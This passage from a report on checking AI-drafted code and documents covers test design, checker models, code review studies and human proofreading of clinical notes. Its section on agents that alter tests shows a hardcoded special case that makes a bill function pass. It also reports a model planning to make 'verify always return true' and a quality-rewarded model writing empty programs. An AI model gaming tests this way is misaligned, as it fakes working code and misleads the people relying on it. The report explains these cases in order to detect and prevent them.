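A model that misreads the specification when it writes the code will probably misread it again when it writes the tests. If it assumes that everyone pays the same share, it may write a test that expects three shares of 33.33, and the faulty bill function will pass. Reflexion is an early method in which a model revises its code until it passes tests the model wrote itself. Kadam reports that on one set of Python problems, those tests had a false-positive rate of 16.3 percent, where a false positive is a wrong program that passes.

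Running the new tests on the old code exposes many bad tests. The vendor Hyrax (2026) describes how FrontierCode, a benchmark for coding agents, does this with the agent's own tests. A test that passes on the unfixed code can't detect the bug. The test that expects 33.33 would fail this check because the original bill function passes that test.

New code has no earlier version to run the tests on, but someone can insert a fault and confirm that a test catches it. For example, removing the `+ 1` from the repaired bill function should make a test fail. A person can also write the properties from the specification before the model drafts anything, so that the model's misreading can't influence them.

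### Agents that alter or special-case tests

An agent that can edit files can make a test pass without correcting the code. It can change the expected result, skip the test or add a special case for the test's input:

```python
    if total == 10000 and n == 3:
        return [3334, 3333, 3333]
```

With these two lines above the original calculation, the bill function passes a test for three people, and a linter or type checker would report no problems.

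Training can encourage this behavior, because developers often reward models for passing tests. Kadam cites a training run in which an advanced model planned to "circumvent the tests by making verify always return true". Rewards based on analyzers have a similar weakness. In another project, a model rewarded only for code quality produced empty programs and comments, which give an analyzer nothing to flag.

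A property test exposes the special case because its random inputs will soon include another bill that doesn't divide evenly. To prevent tampering, the workflow can run the tests from a copy the agent can't edit and keep some of them hidden. A person should review any change the agent makes to a test file, since some changes are legitimate, such as correcting a test that expects the old bug. Agents with web access may also find the answer online. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the benchmark scores runs as zero if they are flagged for consulting pages that contain the solution.

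### What a formal proof covers

Tests can try only a few of the inputs a program might receive, which is the main reason to want a proof. According to Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, people have used proof tools such as Lean to verify cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating systems, but even experts find the work slow. Verifying the core of one operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years. In the trial Galois describes, Claude Code completed many complex proof steps but still needed an expert to direct it.

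Suppose a model tries to prove that programs built from a library can't crash with a memory error. If a bug in the library can cause such a crash, no valid proof is possible until someone fixes it. The finished proof might cover only single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time, and inputs up to a set size.

The proof checker confirms that the proof establishes that statement, but the library's maintainers and the engineers who rely on the library still have to decide whether it is the statement they need. The proof guarantees nothing about a program that runs several threads at once or handles larger inputs. A proof that code has no memory errors also doesn't show that its answers are right. The faulty bill function could have such a proof, because charging 99.99 for a meal that cost 100.00 is not a memory error. Still, reading a property and its assumptions usually takes far less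 time than reviewing the whole program.

### Whether maintainers would merge the code

Code that works may still not be ready to merge into a project. In *Research update towards reconciling slowdown with time horizons* (2025), the evaluation group METR checked whether the main function of agents' pull requests worked, and also looked for missing tests, poor documentation, formatting faults and code that would be hard to maintain. It counted a pull request as ready to merge only if it passed all these checks.

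METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a review of 296 patches that five models had written for three Python projects. Of these, 265 had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The reviewers were four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, and they were not told whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68 percent. After an adjustment for this strictness, they would still have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

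Maintainers rejected some patches because the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. They rejected others because the patch broke existing code or didn't solve the problem, which better tests should have caught. METR told the maintainers not to object to missing tests, which favored the agents. But the agents had only one attempt, while human contributors usually revise their work after comments. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults.

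The newest model in that study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. By September 2026, the leading system scored 97 percent on SWE-bench Verified, according to Kadam, so the benchmark now does little to distinguish the best systems. FrontierCode's standard is closer to a maintainer's. More than 20 maintainers helped build its 150 tasks, and a patch passes only if it has none of the faults that would make a maintainer reject it. Cognition, which also sells the coding agent Devin, reports in *Introducing FrontierCode* that the benchmark has 81 percent fewer false positives than SWE-Bench Pro and that even the most capable models struggled with it.

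One of FrontierCode's criteria is scope. According to Hyrax, a bug fix that also tidies the surrounding code fails, even if the tidying is correct, because the maintainer would have to review that as well. A program can measure the size and location of a change, but a person or a checking model has to decide whether the code is clear enough to maintain.

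## Using a second model to check the draft

A checking model can do two things that the programs in the last two sections can't. It can judge whether the meaning of a passage supports a claim, and it can search a whole document for faults that nobody listed beforehand. In tests from 2026, typical checkers caught about two-thirds of unsupported claims, and the best systems found about seven in ten errors that researchers had planted in scientific papers. Models raise false alarms in both tasks, so someone has to review what they flag.

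### Judging whether a passage supports a claim

The instructions for a support check can be short, as in the example that *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) gives for GPT-6 Astra. The model decides whether the evidence supports every important part of the claim. It must answer "not supported" if any part is missing, contradicted, too broad or numerically wrong, or if the claim adds a cause or detail. It may use only the supplied evidence. Without that last rule, a model that learned in training that a claim is true might accept it with the wrong citation. Under these instructions, the sentence that says Alphabet spent its money "mostly on chips for its Gemini models" should fail against the cash-flow statement, even if it is true.

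*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) tested checkers on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 29,320 claims that people had labeled as supported or unsupported by a document. The usual score is balanced accuracy, the average of the percentage of supported claims a checker accepts and the percentage of unsupported claims it catches. Guessing scores 50. The paper's own system, which combines three models, scored 79.5, about the same as the best single model on the public leaderboard. Two of the three models, used alone, each accepted about 89 percent of supported claims and caught about 67 percent of unsupported ones.

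In a draft with 100 claims, five of them unsupported, a checker with those rates would flag three or four of the unsupported claims and about ten of the 95 supported ones. Roughly three-quarters of its flags would be false alarms. Results also depend on the documents. The combined system scored 91 on one of the collection's eleven datasets and 60 on another.

### Setting up the check

To check whether a claim is supported, the model needs only that claim and its source passages. A search for faults needs more of the text, because two statements that contradict each other may be pages apart. It works better to supply that text in parts than to put the whole document in one prompt. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in research papers from eight fields. GPT-5.5 caught 59.8 percent of them when it read each paper in one prompt. It caught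 71.6 percent with OpenAIReview, a program that gives the model one passage at a time, along with its neighbors and a running summary of the paper so far. Most of the gain came from catching more false claims and faulty experiments. The catch rate for small changes to formulas and numbers rose only from 45.8 to 47.3 percent.

A checking model without the sources can find contradictions within the draft and statements that conflict with what it learned in training. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) describes a GPT-5 checker with no search tool that found a paper had overstated the size of a well-known dataset a hundredfold. But without Amazon's filing, the same checker could not determine that $83.0 billion is the company's property spending for 2024 and not 2025.

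Using a different model for the check may help, because models tend to prefer text they wrote themselves, according to research reviewed in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own experiment suggests that the benefit may be small. Two models proposed quotations for or against each of 300 claims, a third judged what each quotation established, and a program worked out the verdict. When the system reached a verdict, it was right 77 to 81 percent of the time. Replacing the third model with a larger one, or one from another developer, didn't make these verdicts more accurate.

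A larger model can do worse than a smaller one. Working alone on the same evidence, a 9-billion-parameter model gave the right verdict on 186 claims, while a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family did so on 156 because it declined to decide far more often. All the models in this experiment were open-weight, so the results may not hold for the strongest commercial models.

Hiding the drafting model's opinion from the checker also helps. Pavlíček and colleagues cite evidence that a score already in the prompt influences a judging model, even if it is instructed to ignore the score. The checker should therefore get the claim and the passage without the drafter's explanation of why they match.

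Finally, sending the claims that the model rejects to a person, with the passage and the model's reason, avoids losing good claims. In the example of 100 claims, deleting every rejected claim automatically would remove about ten good claims along with three or four bad ones. The model should also be able to answer "cannot tell", although this doesn't prevent every unfounded verdict. When Pavlíček and colleagues removed the relevant evidence, their systems still reached a verdict on 7 to 14 percent of claims.

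### One hundred errors planted in psychology papers

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, measured how well models search for faults by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers, ten in each. Some errors were changes to the text and others were deletions, such as the removal of a sentence explaining how a study had calculated its main measure. The first set of errors was too easy for the models, so Litvak made them subtler. Eleven systems then reviewed the papers between March and June 2026. A language model decided which comments matched a planted error, and Litvak checked a few of its decisions by hand. These are the results for six of the systems:

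| | Errors caught | Comments on the ten papers | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | $0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | $0.18 |
| Refine.ink, a commercial tool | 57 | 305 | about $50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 200 | $0.004 |
| Reviewer3, a commercial tool | 30 | 125 | subscription |

The eleven systems together caught 93 errors. Running the same model three times found no more errors than running it once, so the gain came from using different systems.

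All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. One paper was missing its original disclosure of whether the researchers registered their plans in advance, and its statement that it reported every measure and exclusion. Without those statements, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried several analyses and published the most favorable one, but no system raised this possibility. The study doesn't report how many of the 100 errors were omissions, so the catch rate for omissions is unknown.

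A checklist of what the document should contain, such as each company's year-end in the investment brief, would give the model specific items to look for.

Litvak did not measure false alarms. More than 400 of the 512 comments from GPT-5.5's better run matched no planted error. Some of them may describe real faults in the original papers, and others may be wrong. The problem is larger for the pooled result, because the eleven systems wrote 3,641 comments, or 364 per paper, including duplicates. Planted errors may also differ from the ones researchers make.

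### How many flags are right

People have to examine each flag to measure a checker's precision, the share of its flags that are right. Bianchi and colleagues did this for their GPT-5 checker, which looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, in published AI papers. One GPT-5 call listed possible mistakes, and another tried to remove the false alarms. The researchers then examined 316 flags from 60 papers and confirmed 263, or 83 percent. The checker had reported at least one serious mistake in each of those papers, so its precision on other papers may differ. In a separate test, it caught 60 percent of 90 planted errors.

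Criticism of a study's methods is harder to verify. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three models, which could also read the supplementary files and code.

| | Criticisms judged correct (%) | Correct, important and well supported (%) |
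|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3 | 48.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7 | 53.1 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9 | 50.2 |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1 | 36.2 |

The models made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewers, but their correct ones were more often important. The human reviewers could make any number of criticisms, but each model could make at most five per paper, which may have helped the models avoid minor points.

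The scientists also commented on what the models did badly. The most common complaint was that a model treated normal practice in a field as a fault. In another 37 of the 260 comments, the model said that something was missing when the paper contained it. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 criticized an air pollution study for not correcting a known bias in its climate models, although the paper described the correction in an equation and several lines of text. Kim and colleagues think that models lose such details when they have to summarize long material to stay within their input limit. A person should therefore search the document before acting on a model's claim that something is missing.

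Some checkers find more faults than others but are less precise. Kim and colleagues also built a benchmark in which a model rates the comments in place of the experts. In this benchmark, 94 percent of GPT-5.4's comments were correct, important and well supported, but they covered only 27 percent of the good criticisms human reviewers made. OpenAIReview, running Claude Opus 4.7, covered 41 percent, but only 58 percent of its comments met the same standard.

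GPT-5.4's coverage was low partly because it was limited to five comments. When the researchers let it make 15, coverage rose to 42 percent with no loss of precision. This comparison favors the team's own reviewing system, so another group needs to repeat it.

### Combining two checkers

A second checker can catch errors that the first one misses. If each checker misses a share *m* of unsupported claims and their misses are independent, the share that both miss is *m*². The two models in *GauntletScore* each missed 33 percent, so if their misses were independent, both would miss 11 percent and the pair would catch 89 percent.

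If the checkers each miss a share *m* of the claims and tend to miss the same ones, the share that both miss is *m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*), where ρ is the correlation between their misses. When ρ is 0, this reduces to *m*², the result for independent checkers. When ρ is 1, they always miss the same claims, so the second checker adds nothing. With a correlation of 0.56, both miss 23 percent of the claims.

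The same formula applies to false alarms. The table starts from a checker that flags 67 percent of unsupported claims and 11 percent of supported ones, and assumes the same correlation for misses and false alarms.

| | Unsupported claims flagged (%) | Supported claims flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 67 | 11 |
| Either of two flags the claim, independent | 89 | 21 |
| Either of two flags the claim, correlation 0.56 | 77 | 15 |
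| Both flag the claim, independent | 45 | 1 |
| Both flag the claim, correlation 0.56 | 57 | 7 |

A second checker helps less than half as much if its mistakes are correlated with the first's. Of 100 unsupported claims, 33 escape one checker, 11 escape two independent checkers and 23 escape two correlated ones. Flagging a claim only when both checkers object reduces false alarms, but lets more errors through than using one checker alone. Hobbs and Hinson's system shows a mild version of this trade-off, because it counts evidence against a claim only if two of its three models agree. Compared with the strictest of the three, the system accepted 2.7 percentage points more of the supported claims and caught 2.0 points fewer of the unsupported ones.

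The correlation of 0.56 comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two answers was better. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. That task differs from checking claims against sources, so the figures in the table are only an illustration.

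Hossain and colleagues also estimate how much independent information a group of judges provides, using *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where *n* is the number of judges and ρ is their average correlation. By this measure, the three judges are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones. Ten judges built from smaller open-weight models, with an average correlation of 0.21, are equivalent to about 3.5.

Litvak's results also show that the systems' misses are far from independent. Seven of the 100 errors got past all eleven systems. If misses were independent, the chance of all eleven systems missing a given error would be the product of their miss rates, or about 0.015 percent, and practically none of the 100 errors would have gone undetected.

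Pooling the flags from several systems still catches more errors than any one system does, as long as somebody can check every flag. A majority vote may not help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 percent of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average.

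### Why models miss the same errors

Developers train their models on much of the same text and in similar ways, so if one model is likely to write a false statement, another is probably likely to accept it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated between accurate models, and between models that share a developer or base architecture.

Using a second model from a different developer may not help much when both models are among the strongest. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. Some questions are hard for all models, but adjusting for difficulty, as measured by how smaller models did, left the correlation almost unchanged on one of two datasets and lowered it only slightly on the other. The researchers could not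 identify the cause.

Even a different type of model may make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with decision models, which give probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Both were wrong in largely the same places. The paper suggests several possible reasons, including overly literal reading and similar training, but its data can't distinguish between them.

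Human reviewers repeat each other's points much less than models do. Kim and colleagues paired criticisms of the same paper from different reviewers and found that two models made the same point in 21 percent of pairs, compared with about 3 percent for two people. A human reviewer is therefore likely to add more new points than another model would. A program that works on a different principle can also help. *Beyond fabrication* combined its number checker with a model and reduced the wrong numbers accepted from six to one.

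### What happened when agents reviewed code

Software teams already rely heavily on models to check agent-written code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 59 percent of reviewed, agent-written pull requests in popular projects had comments only from agents, either the one that wrote the pull request or others. People may have looked at some of these without leaving a comment.

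*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of the effects, examined 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 projects. Between the period before AI reviewers and the period with agents, the time to a decision per thousand lines of code fell by 2.5 days in projects that introduced AI reviewers gradually and by 4.5 days in those that moved quickly to agents. The time did not change significantly in projects that had adopted simpler AI reviewers early and heavily.

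The reviews did not get better. Zhong and colleagues measured quality by warning signs in the review process, such as very large changes, missing context, or one reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests. In the periods with AI reviewers, 69 to 76 percent of human-only reviews had at least one warning sign, and most types of review involving AI had more.

Much of the difference came from repeated use of the same reviewer, which is almost inevitable when a project installs one agent for every pull request. The study did not count the bugs that reviewers missed, so it can't show whether the code got worse. But some human reviews were clearly superficial. In one case, an agent summarized a bug fix and the human reviewer replied, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me." The project then merged the fix.

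Estimates of how many comments from code review agents are useful vary widely because researchers define usefulness differently. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied replies to CodeRabbit, a widely used review agent. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) checked whether anyone had marked an agent's comment as resolved. The earlier *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong and colleagues, 2026) counted how many suggested changes ended up in the code.

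| | What counts as useful | Share of agent comments or suggestions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cynthia and colleagues | someone marked the comment as resolved | about 71 |
| Lin and colleagues | a developer replied and accepted it | 36.4 |
| *Human-AI Synergy* | the project adopted the suggested code | 16.6 |

The first figure is probably too high because people also mark comments as resolved to dismiss them. Users of OpenAIReview did so more often for comments they disliked than for ones they liked. The second figure covers only the roughly 9 percent of CodeRabbit's comments that received a reply. Developers rejected 56.3 percent of those, and false alarms accounted for 43 percent of the rejections. Many other rejected comments were technically valid but conflicted with a deliberate choice, such as leaving out error handling in a prototype. For comparison, projects adopted 56.5 percent of the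 code that human reviewers suggested.

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) examined 98 abandoned pull requests that only agents had reviewed. In 60 percent of them, at most 30 percent of the comments concerned a significant problem, such as a crash, a security flaw or poor performance. The researchers identified these comments partly by keywords, so they may have missed useful ones that used other words.

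Projects merged 45 percent of pull requests that only agents had reviewed and 68 percent of those that only people had reviewed. Chowdhury and colleagues attribute part of the gap to unhelpful comments, but they did not measure the comments on merged pull requests. Maintainers may also have ignored some pull requests because they didn't want the change, which would leave an agent as the only reviewer. The researchers recommend giving agents narrow jobs, such as checking for security flaws, and requiring a person's approval before merging.

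## Which errors human readers catch and which they miss

Readers catch most misspellings but miss many errors that leave a sentence readable. In one proofreading experiment, they corrected 76 percent of misspellings but only 39 percent of errors of meaning. In another experiment, people with the source table on screen caught about four in five wrong figures when the error was plain, but fewer than one in three when they had to apply a rule to see it. Omissions can be even harder to catch, because the reader has to know what should have been there.

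### Misspellings and errors of meaning

Shafto (2015), in *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, had 48 people proofread four passages of about 350 words. Each passage contained eight misspellings, eight errors of grammar or punctuation, and eight errors of meaning. An error of meaning replaced one correctly spelled word with another, such as "sun" with "moon", or switched two words, such as "smokers" and "nonsmokers". In the two passages where readers had to find the errors themselves, they corrected 76 percent of the misspellings, 63 percent of the errors of grammar or punctuation, and 39 percent of the errors of meaning. They had seven minutes per passage, far longer than it takes to read 350 words, so lack of time probably doesn't explain the misses.

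A practiced reader recognizes a misspelling almost automatically from a single word, but has to combine several words or sentences to notice an error in meaning. Shafto cites earlier experiments that support this explanation, in which background noise made readers worse at finding errors that depend on context but not at finding misspellings. In Shafto's own experiment, readers aged 64 to 79 found misspellings as well as readers aged 18 to 24 did, but were worse at finding errors in grammar and meaning. The older readers had larger vocabularies, so a lack of word knowledge can't explain the gap.

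Proofreading a sourced draft is often harder than this. A reader can usually tell from the rest of the passage that "moon" is wrong, but can't tell from the sentence "Amazon spent $83.0 billion on property and equipment in 2025" that the figure belongs to 2024.

Skilled readers often overlook a repeated "the" or two short words in the wrong order. One reason is that readers partly see what they expect. *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior* reports that people are less likely to notice errors in predictable words. Language models tend to produce predictable words, so slips in their prose may be easy to overlook, although the experiments did not use text written by models.

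The evidence is mixed on whether knowing a text already helps readers find errors in it. *Proofreading familiar text* reports experiments in which people found errors faster and more accurately in passages they had read before. Another team found the opposite, according to the review of earlier research in *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior*. That team suggested that its results differed because it had shown readers single sentences from the familiar essay instead of the whole essay.

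How people become familiar with a text also seems to affect whether they notice errors in it. People who had typed out a passage were more likely to notice misspellings in it later, but people who had used its information to write their own essay were not. People also find fewer errors in their own essays than in a stranger's. An editor who has rewritten much of a model's draft is partly its author, so someone else should proofread it.

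### Wrong figures with the source on the screen

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested a task much closer to a source check. They recruited 2,784 people in the United States through Prolific, a website where people do research tasks for pay. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table had a statement in the form "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", which the participant had to mark correct or incorrect. Scope 1 covers a company's direct emissions, Scope 2 covers the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 covers other indirect emissions, such as those from business travel.

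The researchers, not an AI, wrote these statements so that they could control the errors. They imitated mistakes that language models had made in an earlier project. The rules for which values counted appeared at the bottom of every screen. For example, a value had to cover the whole company and be an amount in tonnes, not a percentage. Only the last seven tables counted toward the scores, because the first three were part of a separate test. Four of the seven scored tables came with a wrong value and the other three with a right one.

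| The value in the statement | Correct responses (%) |
|---|---|
| Wrong, with altered digits | 82 |
| Wrong, taken from the cell for another year or scope | about 77 |
| Wrong, because it broke one of the rules | 31 |
| Right, but hard to confirm without specialist knowledge | 21 |

Participants can catch a number with wrong digits by searching the table and not finding it, but a value from the wrong cell does appear in the table, so they also have to check its row and column headings. The Amazon sentence contains this second kind of error. Almost a quarter of participants missed it with only one small table to check, and an annual report contains dozens.

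Participants did worse than chance on the value that broke a rule, even though they could read the rules on the same screen. Only 21 percent accepted a correct value in a table from BlackBerry. To confirm it, they had to know that companies can calculate Scope 2 emissions from either the electricity they contract for or the average for the local grid. A lack of specialist knowledge therefore led to a missed error in the first case and false alarms in the second. Amazon's "Technology and infrastructure" line poses the same problem, because a reviewer could mistake it for R&D expense.

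These percentages are less general than they look. The scored tables contained four errors, apparently one of each kind, so a rate may reflect the difficulty of one table as much as the kind of error. If there was one of each, the overall score of about 67 percent implies that participants accepted the two remaining values, which were correct, roughly nine times in ten. People who work with emissions data would probably have done better on the two hard tables. The experiment had no group that read the tables without suggestions, so it can't show how many misses came from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of examining the evidence oneself.

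Participants spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they judged the value correctly or incorrectly, so a manager couldn't have identified the failed checks from the time logs alone.

### Typing the correction, bonuses and attitudes to AI

Beck and colleagues also randomly assigned half the participants to type the correct value whenever they marked one as incorrect. The other half only had to mark it. Those who had to type flagged fewer values, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Some may have avoided the extra work. Others may have looked for the right value and found that the statement already gave it, which would explain some of the drop in false alarms.

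The 2025 preprint gives two different results for overall accuracy. In a direct comparison, the people who had to type were more accurate, at 68 percent versus 66, a statistically significant difference. In a regression that adjusted for participants' age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes and time on the task, accuracy did not differ. The effect is small either way. But accuracy counts missed errors and false alarms equally, and in a document about to go out, a missed error is usually worse than a needless second look. On that basis, the typing requirement did harm. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group flag the errors and another correct them.

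Offering half the participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth had no clear effect. Whether the first three values were all right or all wrong also didn't matter, though the researchers had expected early errors to change how closely people checked later values. They suspect that participants were already trying hard and that the difficulty of the tables limited how well they could do.

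About 1,200 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation a week earlier. Those with less favorable views caught more of the errors and were more accurate overall, although they also raised more false alarms. Participants who had not taken the survey performed much like those who favored AI. Attitudes were not randomly assigned, so something else about the sceptics may explain their better results. It would still be unwise to leave all the checking to the people most enthusiastic about a drafting tool.

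### Errors that physicians left in messages to patients

Readers with specialist knowledge don't always use it when checking a draft. In 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with an AI-generated draft reply to edit and send. Four of the drafts contained errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary of the study, reports that the physicians missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts on average. Each of the four was missed by at least 13 physicians, and only one physician dealt with all four.

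Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors. One draft misspelled the name of a drug, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug, although they were textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

Between 35 and 45 percent of the physicians sent the erroneous drafts unedited. At least 65 percent missed each error, so at least 20 percent must have edited the draft but left the error in. Edits to a document are therefore weak evidence that somebody has checked its facts.

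People caught most misspellings in the proofreading experiments, but Shafto's readers knew that the passages contained errors, and their only task was to find them. The physicians who read the draft with the misspelled drug name were answering patients, and most of the drafts they read were sound. A catch rate from a proofreading test may therefore be much too optimistic for someone whose main aim is to send a message.

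The study is small, and it had no group of physicians writing replies from scratch, some of whom might also have missed the child's ketoacidosis. It does show that qualified readers left serious errors uncorrected even with the patient's own words in front of them.

### An invented procedure in emergency notes

Physicians did better in a test at a hospital in Seoul. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases by hand and, after an hour's break, edited a small model's drafts for the same cases. One draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians deleted them from the note, and the one who didn't was the least experienced.

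This is encouraging, but it comes from a single invented passage. The conditions were also favorable, because each physician had recently written a note on the same patient and could compare the draft with it. A reviewer who receives a finished report from somebody else can't make that comparison.

Song and colleagues also asked three other physicians to rate the notes without knowing how each had been produced. These are the average scores out of five:

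| | Written by hand | Model's draft | Draft edited by a physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |

Editing made the drafts more concise but slightly less complete and, in the raters' view, slightly less correct. The raters agreed only modestly about correctness. In an analysis limited to the first time each rater saw a case, only the gain in conciseness was statistically significant. An average score is also a poor measure of rare errors, because removing one invented splint from 50 notes hardly changes the average, though it may matter a great deal to that patient's next doctor.

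### What review removed from dictated notes

The most striking figures in favor of human review come from dictation. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) report that two different human reviews reduced the share of notes containing at least one clinically significant error from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. *For the record*, a review of research on AI scribes by O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), cites these percentages as a fall in clinically significant errors, rather than in notes containing them.

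Zhou and colleagues examined 217 notes that 144 physicians had dictated in 2016. Speech recognition software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist edited the text, and the physician then reviewed and signed it. To count the errors, the researchers made their own transcripts, playing the recordings repeatedly at different speeds. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's care.

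| | Software output | After the transcriptionist | After the physician signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 8,161 | 461 | 328 |
| Clinically significant errors | 468 | 41 | 21 |
| Notes with a clinically significant error (%) | 63.6 | 14.7 | 7.8 |

The transcriptionists checked the drafts against the source recordings and removed 91 percent of the clinically significant errors. The physicians then removed about half of the remaining 41. Their task was harder in one respect, because the transcriptionists had already dealt with the easy errors, so the two rates don't measure the groups' relative skill. The fall from 63.6 to 7.8 percent includes the transcriptionists' corrections, so it doesn't measure the effect of a clinician reading a draft.

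The study's error counts also show which kinds of error the physicians removed:

| Kind of error | Before the physician's review | After | Reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical wording | 31 | 12 | 61 |
| Word misheard because of unclear speech | 99 | 58 | 41 |
| Missing words | 174 | 133 | 24 |
| Added words | 99 | 81 | 18 |
| Wrong number | 12 | 10 | 17 |

The reductions are net figures, because a physician could also introduce errors, and very few of the errors involved numbers. Still, the physicians were best at removing wording that made no sense, which a reader can notice without the recording. They corrected far fewer of the missing and added words, many of which leave a sentence that reads normally. One patient was prescribed oxycodone every four hours as needed for pain. The software dropped the abbreviation for "as needed", leaving an instruction to take the opioid every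 four hours, and the error remained after both reviews.

Some of the physicians may not have read their notes at all. When transcriptionists can't make out a word, they leave a blank with question marks for the physician to fill in. Sixteen signed notes still contained these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. A validator that blocked signing while any mark remained would have caught all sixteen.

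Doctors' own reports can't show what share of errors they catch, because doctors can report only the errors they notice. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, 44 percent of those who used AI scribes said they found errors in 10 to 30 percent of the documentation.

### Whether a reader can find an omission

O'Kane and colleagues report that omissions account for most errors in AI-generated clinical notes. By their figures, notes left out 3.45 percent of the sentences in a transcript, and 1.47 percent of the sentences in a note contained invented content. Researchers classed 16.7 percent of omissions as major, meaning that they could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 44 percent of invented sentences. Multiplying these rates gives about 0.6 major omissions per 100 transcript sentences and about 0.6 major inventions per 100 note sentences.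 But a transcript normally has many more sentences than the note based on it, so major omissions probably outnumber major inventions in a typical consultation.

Williams argues that only redoing the work can reveal an omission, and that reviewing the output can't do so "even in principle". Suppose one patient tells her doctor about a penicillin allergy and another patient has no allergies. If the scribe leaves out the first patient's allergy, the two notes may be identical. A reader who has only the notes must then judge both the same way, and will be wrong about one of them. The same argument applies to a checking model. The planted errors that all eleven of Litvak's systems missed were omissions.

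Williams deals with court filings, which may omit a decision that binds the court. A lawyer can look up every case a brief cites without discovering the omission. A New York judge has called disregard for binding decisions a major problem in AI-generated filings.

The argument is sound for a reader who has only the document, but most reviewers have other knowledge that can help them find an omission without redoing the work. The doctor who held the consultation may remember the allergy, and a lawyer who practices in the field may know the binding case. Sometimes the draft itself reveals the omission, for example by announcing three companies and describing two.

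Physicians often missed omissions in two studies. Those in Zhou and colleagues' study had dictated the notes themselves, yet their review reduced the number of missing-word errors by only 24 percent. They finished half of the reviews more than 23 hours after the text came back, and may have forgotten the exact wording by then. In Biro and colleagues' test, only five of the 20 physicians flagged the draft that left out the child's diabetic emergency, according to Medical Economics.

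The emergency department study can't settle the question. Song and colleagues found omissions in six of the 50 drafts, but 21 of the 36 notes that physicians had written by hand lacked the same item. The researchers take this as a sign that the items were unimportant. That may be right, but the other 15 notes included the item, so some physicians had thought it worth recording. The study doesn't report whether those physicians put it back when they edited the model's draft.

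A checklist reduces how much a reviewer has to remember. In the pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians rated 356 notes on a form that listed accidental omissions as one of four kinds of error. Such a form prompts reviewers to look for omissions, but they still have to think of what might be missing. A list of specific items to look for, such as allergies, doses and follow-up dates, makes this easier, though it can't help with items nobody thought to include.

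### When reading a draft is effective

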